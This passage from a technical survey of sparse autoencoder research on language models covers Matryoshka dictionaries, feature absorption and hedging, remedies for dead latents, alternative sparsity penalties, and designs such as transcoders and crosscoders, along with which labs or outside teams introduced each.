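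To look beyond this example, Nabeshima matched every latent in the small autoencoders with its closest counterpart in the large ones. The Matryoshka matches were better on average at most places in the model, at least for the smaller dictionaries. This test somewhat favours the Matryoshka design, because its early latents learn under much the same conditions as a small dictionary, but it does show that the large Matryoshka dictionary kept the small one's general latents. The Matryoshka design's reconstruction was slightly worse, often about what an ordinary autoencoder 0.4 times the size would achieve.

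### The Gemma experiments

Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, 500 million tokens each and L0 values from 20 to 320. They compared them with six other designs from SAEBench, which had used the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
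| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka autoencoder cut absorption by about 90%, while the unexplained variance rose from 28% to 30%. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because absorption is an efficient way to use a limited number of active latents. At higher L0, Gemma predicted text about as well with Matryoshka reconstructions as with those of the other designs.

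Matryoshka's advantage in absorption grew with dictionary size. In the December experiments by Bussmann's team, BatchTopK's absorption rate rose to about 0.29 at 36,864 latents, while Matryoshka's stayed near 0.03. About 22 of the 32 Matryoshka latents active on a typical token were among the first 2,304. The autoencoder therefore behaved largely like a narrow dictionary with extra detail available, and narrow dictionaries tend to absorb less.

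The Matryoshka latents also had less in common with one another. The researchers trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the latents' directions to see how well it could rebuild them from shared parts. It explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. Automated interpretability scores for the two designs were similar.

In shorter runs, the team varied the number of prefixes. Ten prefixes gave slightly less absorption than five, but clearly worse predictions and latents that were harder to explain. Three gave better predictions but more absorption. Random sizes performed about as well as fixed ones, with small losses on some tests. The team also tried preventing the larger reconstructions from adjusting the early latents. This reduced absorption at low L0 but made several other scores worse.

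These experiments all used public language models, and Nabeshima's model was very small. The five main Gemma runs used 2.5 billion tokens in total, far fewer than Taggart's ProLU project, but they used a larger model and wider dictionaries.

### Hedging in the first block

The explanation with $p$ and $c$ assumes that the first latent learns the parent's direction exactly. A reader of Nabeshima's post trained a single-latent autoencoder on artificial data and found that it learned a mixture of the parent and its children. A Matryoshka autoencoder with a first prefix of one latent learned a similar mixture.

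*Feature Hedging* traces this to the reconstruction error. A single latent can't represent both features fully, so it does best by leaning slightly towards the child. Suppose the parent appears alone on a share $a$ of tokens and together with the child on a share $b$. If the latent's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with $p$ and there is no bias, the average error is

$$a \sin^2\theta + b\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

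The minimum is where $\tan 2\theta = 2b/a$, so the latent has a child component if the parent and child ever occur together. In one experiment in *Feature Hedging*, the parent occurred alone on 20% of samples ($a = 0.2$) and with the child on 5% ($b = 0.05$). The formula predicts a child component 0.24 times as large as the parent component, and in the trained latent the ratio was about a quarter.

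A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help here, because mixing in some of the child feature never makes the latent fire on more tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, and the first Matryoshka prefix in the joint paper has only 2,048. The design therefore reduces absorption partly by allowing more hedging.

People disagreed about how much this matters. One commenter on Nabeshima's post pointed out that if a parent usually appears with one of two children, the data form three clusters in similar directions, so a latent meaning "one of these clusters is present" would reasonably point somewhere between them. The reader who had found the mixing replied that unless an autoencoder can at least recover the true features in a simple artificial example, researchers have little reason to trust it on a real model.

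*Feature Hedging* also offers a partial remedy, which is to give each prefix its own weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weights might make the two effects cancel. In artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave an almost perfect result, while a weight of zero produced absorption and a very large weight produced hedging.

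On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers set each prefix's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's and trained ten autoencoders for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest of five prefixes a weight of 0.32, did better than the standard Matryoshka or a plain autoencoder on several tests and still had low absorption. Bussmann and colleagues had tried a different set of unequal weights and found more absorption. One weight per prefix can't suit every family of features, because the right balance depends on how often each child feature appears.

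### Strong children and close neighbours

The design also depends on the parent coming before the child in the dictionary. A reader of Nabeshima's post gave an example in which the child would probably come first. The parent appears on 30% of tokens with strength 2, and the child on 15% with strength 10. Frequency times squared strength is 1.2 for the parent and 15 for the child, so the first latent would reduce reconstruction error more by learning the child.

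The best single direction for this data has a component of about 0.98 along $c$ and 0.20 along $p$. A latent with this direction is a child latent that has already absorbed its parent. A second latent can represent the parent when it appears alone, but every prefix that contains this second latent also contains the child latent. The second latent can therefore stay off whenever the child is present, as in a plain autoencoder.

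The reader accepted that this might never happen in a real language model. A parent feature is at least as common as any of its children, so a child must be much stronger to come first. The low absorption rate on Gemma suggests the problem is rare for spelling, but other kinds of features may have stronger children.

Even in the right order, a parent and child may be too close together to be separated often. Nabeshima noted that a random prefix will rarely end between two neighbouring latents. If nine cut-offs were chosen uniformly at random from 25,000 positions, one would fall between a given pair of neighbours in about one batch in 2,800. Nabeshima's method favours short prefixes, so it separates neighbours more often near the start and less often near the end. With fixed prefixes, a parent and child in the same block are never separated, so the loss does not prevent absorption between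 them.

Nabeshima tried 100 prefixes per batch, and at a quick glance the latents looked much the same. On the artificial data, some mixing of parents and children remained even when every possible prefix was included, as would be expected from hedging.

Protecting general latents might also make an autoencoder drop specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analysed a family in which every child contains the parent's direction plus a part of its own with squared length $\alpha^2$. If two children are present, a plain autoencoder can represent them perfectly with two child latents or approximately with one parent latent. The child latents give a lower total loss if the penalty for each active latent is below $2\alpha^2$. In a Matryoshka autoencoder the parent latent is already active, so a child latent removes an error of only $\alpha^2$ and lowers the loss only if the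 penalty is below $\alpha^2$. At a penalty of $1.5\alpha^2$, the Matryoshka autoencoder would drop specific latents that the plain one would keep.

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones. They present the Matryoshka result as a hypothesis that holds only if the smallest prefix has learned the parent's direction. They found the predicted shift in artificial data, but their tests on a real language model used TopK autoencoders.

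### Beyond first letters

Google DeepMind later added a Matryoshka loss to the JumpReLU autoencoders in its Gemma Scope 2 collection, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). But the direct evidence that the design reduces absorption in large language models comes mainly from one spelling task. The task, which uses first letters, suits the design well because a letter is much more common than any one word beginning with it, so their features are likely to be far apart in the dictionary. The test also stops working from layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, where Shi and colleagues report that the letter information has moved to a different token.

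In the joint paper, the Matryoshka autoencoders clearly beat the other designs on two more tests. One removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier that should identify professions. The other switches off the latents for one concept and checks that classifiers for other concepts still work.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) recommends against using either of these two tests. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the audit, both scores fell in some settings as training went on. On the misleading-cue test, an ideal dictionary, with true directions and exact activations, also scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. The audit did not examine the absorption test, and Matryoshka still did better on another test of how well latents separate concepts, which passed the audit.

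Board-game models are another useful check because researchers know exactly what is on the board. Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka autoencoder on a chess model and found no clear advantage. It did about as well as the other autoencoders up to an L0 of 150 and somewhat worse above that. They pointed out that the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 uses a much larger share of them than it would in Gemma.

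Matryoshka did worse on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. Shi and colleagues report that it recovered 0.03% of the 3,200 directions, or about one, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The data had no hierarchy for the prefixes to represent, which put Matryoshka at a disadvantage. But BatchTopK, which has no prefixes, did almost as badly, so nesting is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor result.

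Evidence on interpretability is mixed too. Peter and Søgaard compared Matryoshka autoencoders with ordinary TopK ones pruned to their most important latents. The Matryoshka versions reconstructed activations better at each size, but the pruned TopK latents were easier to interpret. Peter and Søgaard trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as in the joint paper. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the design a strong candidate for large dictionaries but says it still needs less redundancy and latents with more stable meanings.

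Shi and colleagues note that the prefixes also impose an order from general to specific, whether or not the language model organises its features that way. Tests on other kinds of hierarchy would help show how far the benefit extends. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts, using GPT-2. Running a similar test on Matryoshka autoencoders would show whether a latent for a general concept keeps firing on specific examples that are related to it by meaning rather than spelling.

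## Where did the training tricks come from?

Bussmann's team trained its BatchTopK autoencoders with OpenAI's loss term for reviving dead latents. Most training recipes include small borrowed tricks like this one. Few of these tricks have their own paper, and some first appeared as a few paragraphs in a lab's informal notes. Anthropic introduced none of the five main designs but contributed several of these tricks.

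Dead latents look like the best argument that inventors needed a lab's resources, because the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow.

### Restarting dead latents

Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton introduced resampling in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model. Four times during training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They reset each of these dead latents to match an input, favouring inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. An input's chance of selection was proportional to the square of its loss.

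They pointed the latent's encoder and decoder at the chosen input and made its encoder weights a fifth as long as those of the average live latent. The restarted latent therefore fired weakly at first, and only on similar inputs. Even so, each restart made the loss jump, and restarting too often made training diverge.

*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* tested the method on an open one-layer model, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. Giving dead latents ordinary starting weights worked much worse than basing their weights on badly reconstructed inputs. The post also cuts the learning rate to a tenth of its normal value after each resampling and raises it back over 1,000 steps, a refinement that Sam Marks also developed at the same time. This helped, but less than resampling itself. Most of the runs used only about 245 million tokens, so studying dead latents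 in a fairly wide dictionary did not require a lab's budget.

### Why latents die

An open replication also gave Anthropic a clue to the cause. Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and reported in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) that about 60% of the autoencoder's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. These latents seemed to have no meaning, and the autoencoder did almost as well without them. Oddly, nearly all of them had encoder weights pointing in the same direction.

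Templeton and two colleagues suggested in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, that the L1 penalty kills these latents before they learn anything useful. In their account, whenever one of these latents fired, training pushed its score down, partly by lowering its bias. Training also gave the latent weights on a few neurons whose values hardly changed from token to token, which had the same effect as lowering the bias further. All of these latents used the same few neurons, so their encoder directions ended up alike.

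### Ghost grads

By then Anthropic had a second remedy. Adam Jermyn and Templeton described "ghost grads" in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The method gives dead latents a gradient even though they are off. It treats a latent as dead if it has not fired for 2 million tokens, and then works as follows:

1. Compute the autoencoder's error on the input, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
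2. Run the dead latents by themselves, with an exponential function in place of ReLU.
3. Rescale their combined output to half the length of $e$.
4. Measure the squared difference between $e$ and this output.
5. Rescale the result to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total loss.

For a latent with a score of −3, the exponential function gives an output and a slope of about 0.05, while ReLU gives zero for both. Because step 3 makes the output shorter than the error it has to match, training tends to raise the dead latents' scores until they activate again. These latents also learn to represent whatever the live ones miss.

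The method left very few dead latents, and often none. It roughly doubled the compute needed for training, but Anthropic considered this worthwhile for very large autoencoders, where more than half the latents could be dead even with resampling.

Ghost grads did not keep their advantage. In February, Tom Conerly disclosed a bug that had applied them to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. They had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in the first tests on larger ones. According to the March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), other changes and bug fixes had made them unnecessary.

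Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tried ghost grads and found that they did worse than resampling. Multiplying the extra loss by the proportion of dead latents made ghost grads competitive with resampling. In the original version, the extra loss is as large as the reconstruction loss even when only 1% of the latents are dead, a case in which DeepMind's change would reduce it to 1% of that size.

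### Starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder

Anthropic and OpenAI then found, at about the same time, that better starting weights kept many latents from dying. They began with random decoder directions and set the encoder matrix to the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially detected the same direction it added to the reconstruction.

A single new latent shows why this helps. Let $d$ be its decoder direction, with length one. If the encoder also measures $d$, the latent adds $(d \cdot x)\,d$ to the reconstruction, which lowers the squared error by $(d \cdot x)^2$. If the encoder measures an unrelated direction $w$, the latent adds $(w \cdot x)\,d$ instead, and the squared error changes by

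$$(w \cdot x)^2 - 2\,(w \cdot x)(d \cdot x)$$

The second term averages about zero when the two directions are unrelated, so the latent makes the reconstruction worse on average. Training then pushes the latent's score down, and the latent may die before its two directions line up.

Cunningham and colleagues, working outside the labs, had used a close predecessor of this idea in 2023, when they tied the encoder to the decoder throughout training. Anthropic's team had argued against tying them because an untied encoder can adjust its directions to distinguish similar features. Starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and then letting them separate gives new latents a useful gradient without restricting the finished autoencoder.

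Anthropic's version was part of a new recipe in the April 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates*. The recipe also raised the L1 penalty gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, which gave latents time to learn before the penalty reached full strength. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end, so the team stopped using both resampling and ghost grads. The published results came from one-layer and four-layer models, with 131,072 latents in each autoencoder. The team had not tested every change separately, so these results don't show how much the starting weights contributed.

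OpenAI's experiments separated the effects of the different tricks. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, with $k = 32$. Without any remedy, up to 90% of the latents died. Most of the reduction in dead latents came from the matching start and a new auxiliary loss, and the matching start also substantially reduced the reconstruction error.

### OpenAI's auxiliary loss

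The auxiliary loss, called AuxK, is a simpler relative of ghost grads, which Gao and colleagues cited. It first computes the main error $e = x - \hat{x}$. It then ranks only the dead latents and keeps the 512 with the highest scores. The decoder uses these to produce a reconstruction of the error, $\hat{e}$, and the full loss becomes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

Suppose a dead latent scores 0.4 on a token and the weakest of the $k$ selected latents scores 0.9. The dead latent isn't selected, so it has no effect on the main reconstruction and receives no gradient from it. The auxiliary loss uses only the highest-scoring dead latents, so a score of 0.4 may well be enough. Training then moves the latent towards something the main reconstruction missed, and eventually it may score high enough to be selected there too.

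AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute needed for training, because it reuses the scores the encoder already computed. In very large runs, the extra loss occasionally produced an invalid number, and the team set the loss to zero when this happened. Together with the matching start, AuxK kept dead latents to 7% in the GPT-4 autoencoder.

Later teams combined training tricks from different labs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained DeepMind's TopK autoencoders with OpenAI's auxiliary loss. In a June 2024 comparison on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers used a matching initialization for TopK and Gated autoencoders but had not yet added OpenAI's version of ghost grads.

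By the January 2025 issue of its *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic was using DeepMind's JumpReLU with two more remedies of its own. One is a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which gives them a gradient whenever they are off. The other sets the starting biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on every input, which gives each latent a chance to learn early in training.

### Did anyone need a frontier model to see the problem?

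The best evidence that scale matters comes from Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed production model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the April recipe to train three autoencoders on the model's middle layer.

| Latents | Dead at the end | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
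| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The same training recipe produced fewer than 1% dead latents in small experiments but nearly two-thirds in the largest run. Expanding the dictionary eightfold, from 4.2 million to 33.6 million latents, increased the number of live latents only about 4.3 times. Researchers could not have measured this effect with a dictionary of 100,000 latents.

Some of the increase may come from how the team counted. They called a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token. In the dictionary with 33.6 million latents, each latent therefore averaged at most about 90 firings in the sample, compared with about 2,900 in the smallest dictionary. Real but very rare features could have been missed. This probably doesn't explain why 22 million latents never fired, but it means the percentages don't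 measure only failed training.

The Claude results also come from one language model, so they show the effect of widening the dictionary rather than of using a frontier model. OpenAI's 90% figure is more informative on this point because it came from GPT-2 small, an open model, so an outside researcher with enough computing power could have run the same experiment.

The computing needed was large but not out of reach. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in each activation vector, so an autoencoder with 2 million latents has about 3.2 billion weights, roughly 26 times as many as the language model itself. Storing those weights at standard precision, along with their gradients and the optimiser's two running averages, takes about 52 gigabytes. That would fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU if the batches were small. Training on billions of tokens would still be slow and expensive for someone paying for it themselves.

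Dead latents were also a problem in much smaller experiments, though a less severe one. *Research Report*, a forum post about a small model trained on the board game Othello, compares TopK with a "leaky" version that shrinks unselected activations to a very small value instead of setting them to zero. In the best plain TopK run, 15.1% of the latents were dead. None died in the leaky runs, presumably because unselected latents could still receive a gradient. The best leaky autoencoder also had 45 latents that accurately detected the state of a square on the board, compared with 34 for plain TopK and 29 for an L1 penalty. The search was small and guided partly by guesswork, so the author concluded only that the method was worth further study.

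Wide autoencoders on small open models were enough to reveal dead latents, and the first good remedies were also developed on small models. Scale mattered more for finding out which remedies kept working, since ghost grads looked excellent on one layer and the April recipe looked nearly perfect until Anthropic tried it on Claude. This is strong evidence that access to computing power mattered, but much weaker evidence that access to closed weights did.

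### Replacing the L1 penalty with a better curve

Some researchers responded to shrinkage with gates and thresholds, while others kept the ReLU encoder and changed the shape of the penalty. An L1 penalty pushes every active latent down equally hard, but a curved penalty can push weak activations towards zero while barely affecting strong ones. The slopes below show how hard several penalties push at different activation strengths, before any adjustment to their overall weights.

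| Penalty on activation $f$ | Slope at 0.1 | Slope at 1 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ (L1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\sqrt{f}$ | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| $\tanh(f)$ | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| $f^{0.2}$ | 1.26 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The square-root penalty came from outside the frontier labs. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, credited Lucia Quirke, who had trained such autoencoders first and noticed fewer weak activations with no clear meaning. Riggs and Brinkmann tested the penalty on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with dictionaries four times as wide as the activations and 400 million training tokens. It damaged the model's predictions less than L1 did at the same L0 for most sparsity levels, mainly because the reconstructions were closer to the right length. It did worse than L1 below an L0 of about 15. Taking the square root twice worked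 worse than taking it once.

They had started with an even simpler fix, deleting weak activations after training. Setting activations below one fixed threshold to zero could halve L0 while raising the prediction loss by about 0.08. A single threshold for all latents worked better than thresholds based on each latent's range. BatchTopK later also worked well with one shared threshold.

Anthropic tried a tanh penalty at around the same time, following a 2008 paper by Hurley and Rickard. It reported in February 2024 that the penalty often gave much better reconstructions at the same L0, but that the latents were much harder to interpret. Many more of them fired very often, and the most active fired on over 10% of tokens. The team tried a wide range of settings but could not fix this, and put the idea aside. The 2025 recipe used the penalty again, combined with JumpReLU.

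The change that Anthropic considered most important in its April recipe was to weight the L1 penalty by the length of each decoder column:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

Halving an activation and doubling its column leaves the weighted penalty unchanged, so the columns no longer need a fixed length. The penalty still causes shrinkage, which the team listed as a remaining problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind later tried the weighted penalty in their Gated autoencoders and found that they no longer needed resampling.

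### Changing the penalty during training

A penalty on $f^p$ more closely approximates the number of active latents as $p$ approaches zero. An activation of 4 is penalized 16 times as much as one of 0.25 when $p = 1$, but only 1.7 times as much when $p = 0.2$. But a low $p$ makes training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced p-annealing, which starts training with an ordinary L1 penalty and gradually lowers the exponent $p$ from 1 to 0.2. The method adapts p-continuation from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Lowering $p$ also changes the total size of the penalty, so the researchers used recent batches to adjust its coefficient, $\lambda$, and keep the penalty's strength steady. When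 they kept $\lambda$ constant, lowering $p$ gave worse results than using a fixed $p$ from the start.

Researchers tested p-annealing, a new training method, on two eight-layer models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. They checked whether the autoencoders' latents detected facts such as a knight being on a particular square. P-annealing performed about as well as Gated autoencoders, which take more computing power to train, and the researchers could also combine the two.

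The team trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game. Its members were independent researchers or worked at universities, and Benjamin Wright had earlier worked on shrinkage with Lee Sharkey. Board games provided a good way to measure success, which the team needed more than it needed a large language model.

### Controlling L0 and overactive latents

To train JumpReLU towards a chosen L0, as TopK allows, Rajamanoharan and colleagues offered a quadratic penalty around a target $L^\star$:

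$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_0(x)}{L^\star} - 1\right)^2$$

where $L_0(x)$ is the number of latents active on a token. If the target is 100, a token with 150 active latents has a penalty of $0.25\lambda$, and training raises the thresholds to reduce the count. A token with 50 active latents has the same penalty, but here training lowers the thresholds.

As written, the formula applies to each token separately. If one token has 50 active latents and another has 150, the formula penalizes both, even though they average exactly 100. It therefore discourages some of the variation between tokens that made thresholds more flexible than TopK.

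DeepMind used a rescaled version for the autoencoders it trained on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also added a penalty for latents that fire too often in *Gemma Scope 2*. An ordinary L0 penalty is the same for every activation, regardless of which latent produces it, so a latent that is useful on a fifth of all tokens can easily help enough to outweigh its penalty. The extra term penalizes such latents more heavily. A latent's frequency is its average on-off state over a batch, so the gradient estimate that trains the thresholds also works for this term.

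With a strong version of this penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. In their automated tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, frequently active latents were slightly less interpretable, which gives some support for removing them. TopK limits how many latents fire on each token, but not how often any one latent fires across tokens.

### Making wide autoencoders faster

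OpenAI's sparse kernels are the trick most closely tied to a lab's needs. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Gao and colleagues wrote kernels that skip multiplications by zero, both in the decoder and when computing gradients.

A training step involves about six large calculations that need similar amounts of compute, and the kernels greatly reduce the compute needed for five of them. The encoder still has to score every latent to find the top $k$, which limits the theoretical saving to a factor of six. In practice, the encoder accounted for much of the remaining computation. The team also used batches of 131,072 tokens, instead of the usual 2,048 or 4,096, to spread the work efficiently over many GPUs. They had found on GPT-2 small that larger batches made little difference to the final error if they adjusted the other settings.

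Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind also used an approximate method to find the highest scores in TopK, which was much faster than exact ranking and gave similar results.

The DeepMind team later adapted OpenAI's kernels for autoencoders that cover several layers of a language model at once. In a simple implementation, computation grows with the square of the number of layers, because latents in one layer can help reconstruct many others. McDougall and colleagues used the sparse kernels to make computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, though they still had to split the decoder weights across many devices. Outside researchers could write such kernels too, since the savings depend on sparsity, not on whose model supplies the activations. But researchers whose dictionary fits easily on one GPU have much less reason to spend weeks doing it.

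## Does the pattern hold for other sparse autoencoder designs?

Frontier labs published three of the five best-known designs, and outside researchers and mixed teams published the other two. This sample is small, and it is probably biased because adoption by a lab helps make a design well known. Researchers have also proposed designs that change what an autoencoder predicts, how many layers it covers or what it carries over from earlier tokens.

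### End-to-end autoencoders

An ordinary autoencoder learns to copy a model's activations, including parts that later layers barely use. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions instead. Their method puts the reconstruction back into the language model, runs the remaining layers and compares the next-token probabilities with the original ones. Training minimises the difference, along with the usual L1 penalty, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

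At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary autoencoder with about 69 active latents per token raised the prediction loss by 0.145. An end-to-end autoencoder raised it by the same amount with about 28. Shi and colleagues describe a case that helps explain the difference. The ordinary autoencoder had 593 latents clustered around one direction in which the activations varied a lot, while an end-to-end version had two. Yet the model's output hardly changed when activations along that direction were replaced with values from other inputs at positions after the first token.

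Matching the predictions doesn't guarantee that the model reaches them in its usual way. With end-to-end reconstructions, the activations in later layers differed a lot from the originals, so Braun and colleagues added a version that penalises those differences too. This version needed about 37 active latents, and its activations in later layers were about as accurate as the ordinary autoencoder's.

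Three of the four people who developed the end-to-end sparse autoencoder, including Lee Sharkey, worked at Apollo Research. The fourth, Jordan Taylor, was at the University of Queensland and in MATS. The largest language model they used was GPT-2 small, and training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as usual. Training requires the language model's weights, because the gradient has to pass back through the later layers. Someone with only a file of saved GPT-4 activations could therefore train a TopK autoencoder on them, but not an end-to-end one.

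### Transcoders

A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input, using a few active latents. It therefore imitates a step of the model's computation, which makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. Suppose a latent in an early layer has activation $z$ and direction $d$, and a latent in a later layer detects direction $e$. The first latent directly adds

$$z\,(d \cdot e)$$

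to the second one's score. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. If it is 0.5, an activation of 3 adds 1.5 on any input. With ordinary autoencoders, the connection runs through the block's own neurons, so its strength changes from input to input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) published the first detailed study of transcoders, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, but credited the idea to two earlier sources. One was a public code library by Li, Marks and Mueller, which they dated to 2023. The other was a note in the January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, in which Anthropic's team reported interpretable latents but could not yet say whether they were better than an autoencoder's. A discussion with Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the note, inspired the study. Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale, Philippe Chlenski at Columbia and Nanda at DeepMind, so they count as a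 mixed team.

Their largest model was Pythia-1.4B, and each run in their main comparison took between half an hour and three and a half hours on one GPU. They also picked random latents in GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one detected without reading any text that activated it. One latent drew on earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. They guessed it detected semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

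It is less clear how accurately transcoders imitate the model. Dunefsky and colleagues found them at least as accurate as autoencoders on three models, but tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. According to Shi and colleagues, DeepMind found transcoders less accurate in all six layers of Gemma 2 2B that it tested.

### Skip transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from the input to the output:

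$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

With $k = 32$, the sparse part can respond to at most 32 directions of the input on any one token. The matrix $W_{skip}$ can respond to all of them, so it can handle the roughly linear part of the block's work and leave the rest to the latents. On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, the results were:

| | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
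|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction loss, $k = 32$ | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Increase in prediction loss, $k = 64$ | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Automated interpretability score, $k = 32$ | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |

The plain transcoders were easier to interpret than the autoencoders but worsened predictions more, which agrees with DeepMind's result. Adding a skip connection removed that disadvantage and increased the number of weights by only about 1%. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model in the study, the skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an autoencoder. The comparisons slightly favour the skip transcoder because no latent explains what passes through $W_{skip}$.

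All three authors worked at EleutherAI, and they credit Nora Belrose with the idea in their statement of contributions. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) used the same formula on Pythia-160M in the same month, but the statement by Paulo and colleagues is the clearest evidence of who introduced it. Later that year, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used skip transcoders to compare ordinary latents with latents that can only be on or off.

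### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A concept can persist through many layers of a model, and separate autoencoders then have to learn it again at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which shares one set of latents across layers:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{enc}\, a^{l}(x) + b_{enc}\Big)$$

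Here $a^l(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for every layer, so its direction can change between layers. In Yun and colleagues' earlier dictionary for BERT, each direction was the same at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues described that dictionary work as the first they knew of to track learned features across layers. They also mentioned forthcoming work by Baskaran and Sklar on the same general idea.

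Everyone who wrote the crosscoder note worked at Anthropic. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder achieved a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. But training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 autoencoders that each have as many latents as the crosscoder. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

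The team trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest model in the note, before and after fine-tuning. They found 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each version, most with no obvious meaning. Only Anthropic could have run this experiment on Claude, but the method also works on public models. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* applied it to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, using 16,384 latents.

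The same note describes early experiments with cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the activations at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Anthropic published a fuller version in 2025.

### Mixture-of-experts autoencoders

In the mixture-of-experts design that OpenAI's TopK paper had suggested, a small router sends each activation vector to one of several smaller autoencoders, called experts, and only that expert scores its latents. If a dictionary with 16 million latents were split among 64 experts of equal size, the encoder would score about 262,000 latents per token instead of all 16 million. The drawback is that several experts may have to learn the same feature.

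Later in 2024, Anish Mudide, Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT and Oxford built a design of this kind, the Switch autoencoder, and tested it on GPT-2 small, an open-weight model. So a frontier lab publicly suggested the general direction, and university researchers worked out a design.

### Three designs from 2026

Researchers published many more designs in 2025 and 2026 than fit in one table. Of three examples from 2026, one changes the activation function, another adds memory, and the third changes the training procedure.

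Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replaced the fixed activation function with a learned ratio of two polynomials, $P(t)/Q(t)$, and set any negative result to zero. Choosing $P(t) = t$ and $Q(t) = 1$ gives ReLU, so the best rational autoencoder reconstructs at least as well as the best ReLU one at the same sparsity. All the latents share the same function, which adds only 20 numbers to the autoencoder. The method trains an existing autoencoder further for about 4 to 25 minutes on one consumer GPU, not counting the time spent training the original.

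Naiyu Yin and Yue Yu of Lehigh University proposed the rational design in June 2026. Maosen Tang and Alex Townsend of Cornell joined them for the second version and contributed to the theory. The largest model they used was Gemma 2 2B.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each latent a memory. If $a_t$ is its new activation on token $t$, the decoder uses the running value

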